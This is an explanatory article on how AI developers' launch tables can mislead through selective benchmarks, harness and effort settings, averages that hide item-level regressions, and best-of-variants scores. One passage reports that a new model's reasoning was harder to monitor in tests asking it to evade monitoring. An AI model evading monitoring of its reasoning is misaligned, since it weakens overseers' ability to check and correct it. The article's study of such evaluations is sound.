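# Selective Reporting of Benchmark Gains and Regressions in AI Model Updates

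## What is decided when one AI model replaces another, and on what evidence?

A model update replaces an AI model in use with a newer version, under the same name or a new one. The model in use is the incumbent, and the model proposed to replace it is the candidate. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, release new versions every few months. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days. Everyone who relies on an incumbent then has to judge whether the candidate would do their work better or worse. The most readily available evidence is usually a page of test scores chosen by the candidate's developer.

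### Release, migration and authorisation

An update involves up to three decisions. The developer decides whether to release the new model. A customer, such as an insurer whose claims handling is built on the current model, decides whether to migrate. A regulator, where one has the power, decides whether to authorise the new model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes developers and regulators, who use test results to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, from adopters, who use them to judge whether it can automate particular tasks in their organisation.

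Whoever makes each decision can mistakenly approve a candidate that is worse in some way that matters, or refuse a better one. If a developer wrongly approves a model, much of the harm falls on users who get worse answers and on customers whose products break. The developer bears only a share of it, through complaints and lost trust. If it wrongly refuses a model, it bears most of the loss itself, because the money it spent on training earns nothing and rivals take its customers. So, unless the new model would fail spectacularly, a developer has more reason to fear holding back a good model than releasing an uneven one.

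A customer and its own clients bear nearly all the consequences of either error, switching by mistake or staying by mistake. Switching also takes work. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error when a program forces it to use a particular tool, so a customer whose code does that has to rewrite it before learning whether the model is any better. A customer that stays by mistake pays for an inferior model. It can correct either error while the old model remains on sale, but developers eventually retire old models. A new model's release still leaves customers to decide whether to use it. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that enterprise access to the model is off until administrators enable it.

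When a regulator wrongly authorises a model, the harm can reach people who never used it, and officials take the blame. A wrongful refusal harms the developer and would-be users, most of whom never find out what they missed and so never complain. The US federal government has left this decision largely to developers. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials had disclosed neither the document nor the metrics.

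The right decision about a candidate model can differ between parties. A model that is safe and better on average is still the wrong purchase for an insurer if it handles claims worse than the model it would replace.

### Benchmarks, averages and settings

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The items may be multiple-choice questions, broken programs to repair, or office tasks to carry out on a simulated computer. Benchmarks take fewer resources than the alternatives, and the US standards institute NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. NIST counts procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the people who read the results. Other evidence includes adversarial probing of a model's safeguards, which is outside the scope of NAAIMES (2026),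 guidance from an international network of government evaluators.

An aggregate score is one number that summarises many items or many benchmarks, usually an average. A prominent example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Anthropic and Google both cite it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The score depends heavily on which tasks the index includes. In version 4.1.1, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and its incumbent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9, a gap of 0.3 points. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and its 9 September post (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Astra a score of 53, six points ahead of Sol.

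Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, prompts and memory and handles retries during a test. The clearest measurement of this effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation gives to models without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports runs of the same model in two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. It reached 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

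Scores also depend on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum. It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, better than at low effort, so more reasoning did not always raise the score. In the Provider Adapter harness, effort made little difference, and Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. An accurate report of Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore give a figure as low as 17.5% or as high as 99.9%, depending on the harness and effort setting.

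OpenAI has a decent argument for using the more favorable harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record as it grew. When the reasoning was retained and the history condensed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses those settings in its own products, so the higher score is more informative for customers who would use them too. ARC Prize's common interface is better for comparing different developers' models under equal conditions. Either harness is suitable for judging an update, provided the incumbent and the candidate both run in it.

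### Reading a launch table

The table in OpenAI's launch post for Astra has 40 rows in nine groups, from computer use to abstract reasoning. Its columns show the candidate first, then the incumbent, then four rivals: three Claude models from Anthropic and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These six rows are examples and include two of the rivals.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra (candidate) | GPT-5.6 Sol (incumbent) | Claude Fable 5.1 (rival) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (rival) |
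|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | – |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | – | 65.0% | – |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 (attacks on recent software flaws) | 39.0% | 5.5% | – | – |
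| ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) | 99.9% | 7.8% | – | – |

The columns that matter most to anyone deciding on the update are those for Astra, the candidate, and the model it would replace. Both models have a figure in 38 of the 40 rows, and Astra is ahead in all 38. OpenAI did include five rows in which Astra trails at least one rival.

Gemini has a score in only eight rows of the table. OpenAI explains some of the missing scores. It says it left the Claude Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions. But it gives no reason in the footnotes for Sol's missing score on Humanity's Last Exam.

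The test conditions are in the table's 17 footnotes, and a few of them change what a row means. According to one, Astra ran ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's own harness. The footnote omits that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, a mismatch that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous gain. OpenAI's own 38.3% for Sol can't be used in this comparison because it comes from a different set of games. According to another footnote, Sol's 5.5% on the recent ExploitBench is an artefact of a limit on the number of turns, and Sol scored 11.5% with fewer such limits. According to a third, the scores listed under Claude Fable on two benchmarks come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.

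According to a note under the table, each score is the highest achieved at any effort level. On ARC-AGI-3, that was the run at high effort, because the run at maximum effort scored slightly lower, at 98.6%. The difference is trivial here, but the rule matters to customers, who will choose and pay for one effort level and can't see from the table which level produced each score. The table also has no row for cost. Artificial Analysis found that Astra costs two and a half times as much as Sol per unit of text, and about 60% more per task on its index at maximum effort.

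### Regressions, selective reporting and other faults

A regression is something the candidate model does worse than the incumbent. Astra regressed on GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of paid work from 44 occupations, where Artificial Analysis rated it about 45 Elo points below Sol (Elo is a rating scale borrowed from chess). Astra also took fewer turns per task, 24 against Sol's 45. On DeepSWE, Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 68% and Sol at 72%, but OpenAI's table puts Astra slightly ahead.

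OpenAI itself disclosed one regression in the body of the launch post. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. The table has no row for this result.

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish, or under which settings, after seeing how they came out. A developer that fixes a short list of benchmarks before testing and publishes every result is not reporting selectively. OpenAI's table has no GDPval row, although Artificial Analysis adapted the benchmark from OpenAI's own dataset. The table alone can't show whether OpenAI left out a result it had seen, never ran the test on Astra, or dropped the test from its list months earlier.

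In the July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluations, distinguishes selective reporting from three other faults that people often confuse with it. The distinction is useful because each fault needs a different remedy.

An invented score is one that no run of the model produced. Chan considers outright fraud rare, and a rerun by someone else would expose it. A real score attached to the wrong model is a less clear-cut case. Critics accused Meta of this in 2025, saying that its published results for Llama 4 came from an internal build and not the public one.

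A score can also be accurate but partly measure memory, if the test questions leaked into the training data. Rerunning the test reproduces the inflated score, so the model has to be tested on items it cannot have seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on blind data for this reason. OpenAI had the same worry about ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100%, and built the June–August version from new vulnerabilities. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, but leakage may not explain the whole drop, since OpenAI warns that some of the new items may be impossible to solve.

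Finally, a benchmark can fail to measure what it claims to. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning mostly cover science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics. Chan gives the example of OpenAI's early InstructGPT model, whose benchmark scores fell when it was trained to follow instructions, even though people preferred its answers. Solving this problem requires a better test, because neither new questions nor an honest auditor would help.

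Selective reporting can persist even with all of those remedies in place. Every reported number may come from a real run on unseen items in a sound benchmark, but readers may still be misled because other results were left out, and only those results can correct the false impression.

### Who holds the results

Developers hold most of the missing results. They test candidate models throughout development, long before anyone outside has access, and Baack and colleagues argue that the published benchmarks are unlikely to reflect the full set a company runs internally. In 2025, 63.2% of the benchmarks in release announcements appeared in only one developer's announcements. Eight of the 40 rows in the Astra table are labelled "internal", so nobody else can readily repeat those tests.

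Outsiders also face obstacles after release. Testing can be expensive, and ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 on each combination of harness and effort level. Safeguards can also interfere with testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when independent organisations tried to test Claude Fable 5, it refused some prompts and passed others to a weaker model, so the testers could not fully evaluate it. A customer can collect excellent evidence, but only about its own tasks and only once it has access to the model. Even without bad faith, the company that built the candidate has the most data about it and the most to gain from the update.

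A short, selected list of benchmark results can still be honest and useful. Hundreds of internal results, many from abandoned builds or broken tests, would help few readers. Chan, though sceptical, holds that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct and that large gaps are good evidence of a better model, but that other considerations can outweigh small gaps. By that standard, a mathematician can take the jump from 83.0% to 97.6% on FrontierMath seriously, but a difference of 0.3 points on an index doesn't justify switching models.

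A developer can also choose which results to publish and still include some losses, as the five rows where rivals did better show. Those rows help someone choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic. They are less useful to a customer already running Sol, who needs to know what would get worse after a switch to Astra. The table includes no example of that.

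## How can a model's average score rise while much of its work gets worse?

A candidate can beat the incumbent in every row of a launch table and still fail at things the incumbent did well. An accuracy score is a count of right answers, and it comes out the same whichever items those answers belong to. When one model replaces another, some items go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, and the score moves only by the difference:

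change in accuracy = share of items gained − share of items lost

Take a benchmark of 1,000 items on which the incumbent gets 700 right and the candidate gets 720 right.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| Incumbent wrong | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The score rises by 2 points even though 80 of the 700 answers that used to be right (11.4%) are now wrong. An item that the incumbent answered correctly and the candidate answers wrongly is usually called a negative flip, so this update has 80 of them.

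The two scores alone don't determine the number of flips. The candidate might have gained 20 items and lost none, or gained all 300 that the incumbent missed and lost 280. In the second case, 40% of the formerly right answers are now wrong, but the score still rises by 2 points. A model can't have more negative flips than errors, so the maximum possible loss shrinks as the candidate's score rises. Astra, which scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, could have lost at most 2.4% of the problems, while a candidate that scores 50% could have lost up to half the benchmark.

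Researchers calculate flip rates in two ways and sometimes use the same name for both. Dividing the 80 flips by all 1,000 items gives 8.0%, while dividing them by the 700 items the old model answered correctly gives 11.4%. A customer already using the old model will usually want the 11.4% figure, since it estimates the chance that a correct answer will become wrong after the update.

### The weights behind an average

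Averaging over several kinds of task can also hide losses. Suppose a candidate model gains 10 points on coding and 2 on summarising, but loses 6 on handling insurance claims. A benchmark that weights the three equally shows a gain of 2 points. For an insurer whose work is 10% coding, 10% summarising and 80% claims, the change is 1.0 + 0.2 − 4.8, a loss of 3.6 points.

Both averages are correct, but they apply to different workloads. If claims make up more than half of a customer's work and the rest is split evenly between coding and summarising, the update lowers that customer's average score.

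A task the benchmark leaves out has zero weight in the average, however much of a customer's work it makes up. In July 2026, for example, Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared GPT-5.5 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 711 private office workflows in six industries, such as airlines and logistics. The model had to read records and policies and leave a database in exactly the right state. Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of this kind of work, but on the private workflows it scored 3.7 points lower at medium reasoning effort and 4.0 points lower at a higher setting.

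The 3.7-point loss depends on how the results are weighted. Toloka gave each industry equal weight, which favoured Sol because manufacturing, the one industry where Sol improved, had relatively few tasks. With equal weight for each task, the loss was 4.4 points. Toloka runs its own ranking of models, so it has an interest in showing that public leaderboards are not enough. It tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and Sol in July, and says it can't rule out that OpenAI changed something on its servers in between.

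*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) recounts how OpenAI itself overlooked a problem with usage quotas by relying on averages. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that before Sol's launch the team had focused on average and median usage and had missed cases in which usage was substantially higher. Xu and Wu's own experiment concerns right and wrong answers, and it is the most careful measurement so far of what an aggregate score leaves out when a commercial model changes.

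### Three GPT updates, item by item

When OpenAI launched Sol, it claimed that the model outperformed previous models across coding, knowledge work, cybersecurity and science. Xu and Wu took the perspective of a customer who changes only the model name in its software. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sol, all at medium effort, on 900 public items. These were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard, and the 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

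A language model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so a single changed answer may mean nothing. Xu and Wu therefore gave each model every item 50 times, for 135,000 responses in all, and compared pass rates. They counted an item as reliably improved or reliably regressed only if its pass rate changed by at least 20 percentage points (10 answers out of 50) and the difference passed a significance test, corrected for testing hundreds of items at once. They counted an item as practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within 20 points of zero, and classed all other items as inconclusive.

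They also checked whether the rule would find changes where there were none. For each item, they pooled the two models' 100 answers and split them at random into two groups of 50, then reran the whole classification. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison. In at least 95% of the shuffles, the rule classified no items as changed.

Xu and Wu's main results are below. The change in score is in percentage points, and the other columns give shares of the items.

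| Update | Benchmark | Change in score | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
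| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

Every row of the table contains both improvements and regressions. The biggest gain, 7.3 points on Omni-MATH hard, came with reliable regressions on 6.0% of the items. In the six rows where the score rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items regressed. The paper's abstract puts the 7.3-point gain and the 8.3% regression rate in one sentence, but the 8.3% comes from IFBench, where the score rose by only 1.9 points.

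Some of these shares represent only a few items. The sample has 100 Omni-MATH hard problems, so 6.0% is six problems. With a 25-point threshold instead of a 20-point one, the count would be three.

On Omni-MATH hard, the score rose 7.3 points, although the improved share minus the regressed share is 11.0 points (17.0 minus 6.0). The two figures matched in the 1,000-item example, but here each item has a pass rate, and the score is the average of those rates. An item that drops from 90% to 10% lowers the average four times as much as one that drops from 50% to 30%, though each counts as one regression. Changes too small or uncertain to classify as improvements or regressions also move the average.

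The same results, broken down by subject, include a real example of the weighting problem. GPT-5.5 scored 2.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on SuperGPQA overall but 3.2 points lower on its medical questions. There are only 57 medical questions, so this is weak evidence about medicine in general. Sol then scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the same questions.

The IFBench results depend on how strict the scoring is. The benchmark's official scoring program has a strict mode and a loose mode, which applies the same checks after cleaning up surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Nearly all of the regression was in formatting. Out of 15,000 responses from each model, Sol had 585 fewer correct ones under strict scoring and 581 more that failed only on format.

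A person reading the output would hardly notice most of these failures. But if a customer's software expects an exact format, a response it can't parse is as useless as a wrong one, so the 3.9-point difference matters to that customer.

Xu and Wu tested one developer's models on three benchmarks at one effort setting, so their percentages may not hold elsewhere. They also screened eleven candidate benchmarks and dropped those on which the models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong, including MMLU-Pro, where only two of 30 sampled questions were informative. A customer's routine work may be more like MMLU-Pro than olympiad mathematics, in which case far fewer items would flip.

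Some of the losses may also be recoverable. Xu and Wu kept every prompt the same, but customers tune their prompts to a particular model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes how one business moves its products to new models, warns against judging a new model with a prompt that doesn't suit it. A customer might get some of the lost formatting back by rewriting its prompts, but it would first have to know about the loss.

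*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) provides some evidence from other developers' models. Cacioli ran two small open models and their successors ten times each on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, with 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably worse. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, with 15.3% improved and 12.7% worse. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, while both improved in economics and psychology. A physicist or a lawyer could not have learned from the total scores which update made the model worse in their field. The Qwen result is less certain because Cacioli's shuffling check showed that chance could produce that many regressions.

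### Negative flips before and since the chatbots

Researchers had described the problem well before commercial chatbots existed, first in image classifiers. Xie, Lai and colleagues extended the idea to language in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). They trained BERT, an early language model, on standard classification tasks and then replaced it with other models. Across the updates and tasks they highlighted, at least 1.98% of items went from right to wrong, while accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 points. When they switched to a larger BERT on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of items went from right to wrong, about eight times the gain.

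They also retrained the same BERT model with a different random seed, the number that sets its random starting point. On one paraphrase task, the average accuracy was 86.03% both before and after, yet 4.17% of the items had gone from right to wrong. Because the average hadn't changed, an equal share had gone from wrong to right. Two training runs can therefore reach the same score with different mistakes, without anyone making a bad decision. A customer who insisted on no negative flips would have to reject almost any update, including a rerun of the same training.

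Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found the same thing in larger models. They adapted Llama 1 and Llama 2 to several tasks and compared the results. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, so a launch table would have shown almost no change. But 10.27% of the items went from right to wrong, and slightly more went from wrong to right.

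On school mathematics problems, the score rose from 24.45% to 33.09%, but 8.49% of the problems went from right to wrong. That is more than a third of the problems Llama 1 had solved. Echterhoff and colleagues also argue for counting items that both models get wrong in different ways, since users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

Developers can reduce flips during training, mainly through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Xie and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one on training examples where the new model would otherwise have introduced a flip. This cut flips by 30.6% on average for the retrained BERT and by 36.3% for the larger one. A majority vote among five new models cut flips by 55.9% for the retrained BERT and by 20.6% for the larger one, but deploying it requires running all five models.

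Echterhoff and colleagues instead trained a small add-on to the new model. They trained it to imitate the new model where the add-on predicted the next piece of text correctly, and the old model where it didn't. On HellaSwag, this removed about 40% of the flips from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and raised accuracy to 79.53%. It helped much less where the new model was far stronger than the old one. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, two small Microsoft models, it removed at most about 5% of flips on multiple-choice tests, and from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, flips on HellaSwag rose slightly.

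Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, tried a simpler method, averaging the weights of the old and new models in an adjustable ratio. When text classifiers were updated with new training data, this reduced flips by up to three times without lowering the new model's accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reduces flips in image classifiers, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the flip rate as a constraint when training a model to decline questions it can't answer.

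All of these methods require access to the model's training or internals. Customers who use closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic can't apply them, so the developer alone decides how much effort to put into preserving answers that the earlier version got right.

If customers could predict which answers would go wrong, they could send only those questions to the old model for as long as it's available. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested ways to predict this on five updates of small open models and on the much bigger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. They compared simple signals, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, with measures of how far its behaviour had moved from the old model's. No signal was best in every case. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics,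 while measures of movement added information more often on harder mathematics and code.

The old model's uncertainty only partly predicts which answers flip. Sheng and Lu measured how often a signal ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen item that stayed right, where 0.5 is chance. The old model's lack of confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro in the five main updates, but only between 0.44 and 0.64 on a set of programming problems. The new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on MMLU-Pro when they assumed it was already known which old answers were right, but only between 0.59 and 0.63 without that assumption.

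They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Going back to the old model repairs some flips but loses correct answers that only the new model gives. Several of the signals also come from inside the model, so customers of closed models couldn't compute those signals. For now, running both models on the same work is the dependable way to find out what an update breaks.

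### Is a net gain enough?

A net gain is a good reason to switch models when the items are interchangeable and every error does the same harm. A customer who rejects the candidate because it loses 80 correct answers also gives up the 100 it gains. A company that wants to sort 1,000 old documents once, and has built nothing around either model, should take the one that gets 720 right.

It stops being right when a loss costs more than an equal gain is worth. Leaving aside the price of the model and the work of switching, an update pays off if

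items gained × value of a gain > items lost × cost of a loss

With 100 gains and 80 losses, the update is worth having unless a loss does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a gain does good. For Llama 2 on HellaSwag, that threshold was only about 1.02. For GPT-5.5 on Omni-MATH hard, it was nearly 3, counting only the reliable changes. A mathematician who cares no more about the six lost problems than about the ones gained should probably update.

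*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the harm from losses was large enough to cancel the gain. Paid online workers sorted objects into defective and sound ones with the help of an AI assistant that was right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as failing on every blue square. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from the assistant and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also get the correct answer without the assistant, for no pay.

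Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced some workers' assistant with one that was right 85% of the time. Workers did better when the new assistant was wrong only about objects the old one had also got wrong, but when it made new errors, they did worse than workers who got no update.

This follows from the payoffs. A worker who knows exactly when the 80% accurate assistant fails earns 3.2 cents per object on average, compared with 1 cent for a worker who accepts everything from the 85% accurate assistant. Knowing where the errors were therefore raised earnings more than the extra five points of accuracy did.

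This was an artificial game, and the researchers set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes work. Performance also partly recovered as the workers learned the new pattern. But they got feedback after every object, which few people who use an AI system at work do. Bansal and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a more accurate system that makes errors on those patients, and the doctor has no way of knowing.

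Something similar can happen in a company where no single user has learned a model's habits. Companies stop checking the kinds of answers the old model has gotten right for months, and they leave people in charge of the tasks it can't do. By definition, every negative flip falls on something the old model got right, so the new errors appear in work that nobody is checking. The gains come on tasks that people still do by hand, and they save nothing until the company notices and changes its process.

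Toloka's results fit this worry, with the same caveats as before. At medium effort, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the hardest fifth of the workflows. Its biggest losses, of 7.9 and 5.4 points, were on tasks of moderate to low difficulty, the ones a company would be most likely to have automated already. In two-thirds of the cases where a workflow went from reliable success to reliable failure, the cause was an unnecessary action, such as creating a duplicate ticket, or a wrong value in the database. Someone has to find and undo those errors, which can take longer than doing the task by hand.

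Schumann and colleagues point out that people notice at once when a consumer product such as a voice assistant misunderstands a request they make every day, but notice better overall accuracy only over time. An update may also help some users and hurt others, so an average over all users is a poor guide to its effect on any one of them. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, trained updates to suit particular users, and improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users.

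The reply gets stronger again with time, because a customer can rarely keep the incumbent for good. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* estimates that models are retired and customers forced to migrate roughly every 12 months. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five migrations away from retired models happened after the model had stopped answering. Once the incumbent is gone, a customer can't refuse the update over the 80 lost answers, but it still needs to know which 80 they are so that it can assign people to check them again.

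## How can a launch report mislead when every number in it is true?

Xu and Wu could count negative flips because they ran all three GPT models themselves. Most people who have to judge an update see only the developer's launch table. The developer chooses which tests to report, which build of the model to run, which harness and effort level to use, and which other models to include for comparison. It can make every one of these choices in the new model's favour and still report every number accurately.

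*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) describes 44 practices that can undermine reported results, nearly all of them short of fraud. It gives examples to show that the practices exist but doesn't estimate how common they are.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Suppose the candidate and the incumbent are equally good, and the developer runs both on 20 independent benchmarks. Luck decides each comparison, so the candidate has a 50% chance of coming out ahead on any one of them, leaving aside ties. The developer wants five gains to print. It falls short only if the candidate wins four comparisons or fewer:

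P(four or fewer) = (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 = 0.6%

The numbers in brackets are the ways the candidate can win none, one, two, three and four of the 20 comparisons. So the developer has a 99.4% chance of finding at least five gains, even though the candidate is no better. If the developer had named five benchmarks before testing, the candidate's chance of winning all five would have been 1 in 32, or about 3%.

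The gains can also look sizable. If every score has a standard error of 2 points (the typical size of its chance error), the five largest of the 20 differences will average about 3.4 points.

Real benchmarks overlap, which makes finding five gains less certain. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data at least partly cover mathematics, so a model that is slightly weak at mathematics may lose on many of them at once. In the extreme case, where all 20 comparisons always come out the same way, the chance of finding five gains drops to 50%.

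Astra beat Sol in all 38 rows where OpenAI printed a score for both. Suppose the models were equal and the tests were independent. If OpenAI had chosen those 38 tests in advance, the chance of Astra winning all of them would be about 1 in 275 billion. But if OpenAI had run 100 tests and printed only Astra's wins, it would have had at least 38 wins to print more than 99% of the time. The count of wins is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

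The size of the gains is much better evidence. In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science and Sol scored 22.4%, and luck doesn't produce a 42-point gap. On LifeSciBench, the scores were 60.3% and 59.9%. A developer with enough tests to choose from could find plenty of gaps that small between two equal models.

A model can also improve on one test and regress on another that seems to measure the same ability. OpenAI's table has two rows for long context, both from MRCR, a test in which a model has to find particular passages in a very long conversation. Astra improved on Sol in both, from 91.5% to 100.0% and from 73.8% to 96.3%. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis found that Astra had regressed on long-context reasoning, banking support and scientific Python. Finding a passage and reasoning over a long document are different tasks, so both long-context results can be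 right. A customer who uses the model to read long contracts would want to see both.

Hallucination, where a model makes things up, is another example. Astra's rate is 4.2% on OpenAI's internal benchmark, while TNW reports 51% on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for Sol. Both tests show an improvement, but someone who has seen only the 4.2% will probably check far fewer of the model's answers than someone who has seen the 51%.

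Baack and colleagues recorded by hand every benchmark in the main announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, most were used by a single developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Only a few, such as GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, were widely used. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on what they wanted to say about the model.

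These figures show that the evidence is fragmented, but not which results anyone withheld. A benchmark might appear only once because it is highly specialised, or because it came out in December. Baack and colleagues also excluded model cards and technical documentation, where a developer may well report results that it left out of the announcement.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) cites the study for the claim that developers publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and don't disclose the others. That claim is plausible, but the data don't establish it, because that would require the list of tests a developer ran.

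### Choosing the best of several variants

Developers usually finish training with several variants of a model and pick one. If they pick the one with the highest score and publish that score, it will be too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good.

Suppose there are ten equal variants, and each score has an independent chance error with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of ten draws from a standard bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The winning variant will therefore look about 3.1 points better than it is (1.54 × 2). The same calculation for other numbers of variants gives:

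| Equal variants tested | Average excess, in standard errors | Average excess in the published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |

On a 500-question benchmark, a score of 70% has a standard error of roughly 2 points. If the launch table compares the incumbent's score from a single test with the best score from ten variants of the candidate, it will show a gain of about 3 points even if none of the variants is better than the incumbent. Most or all of that gain would disappear in a fresh test of the winning variant.

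The excess is smaller if the variants answer the same questions, because then they share some of their luck. If some variants really are better, choosing the top scorer also captures a real improvement, which is a good reason to test ten of them. The problem is publishing the same score that was used to choose the winner.

A developer can use the same trick with repeated runs of one model. Leech and colleagues report that the gap between the best and worst of ten runs can reach 10% on GPQA. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran a cheap benchmark of everyday tasks once a day in the second half of August 2026, and the top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places. A developer could also truthfully report the ranking from whichever day suited it.

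### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

The best-documented case of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models, and developers advertise their place in the ranking.

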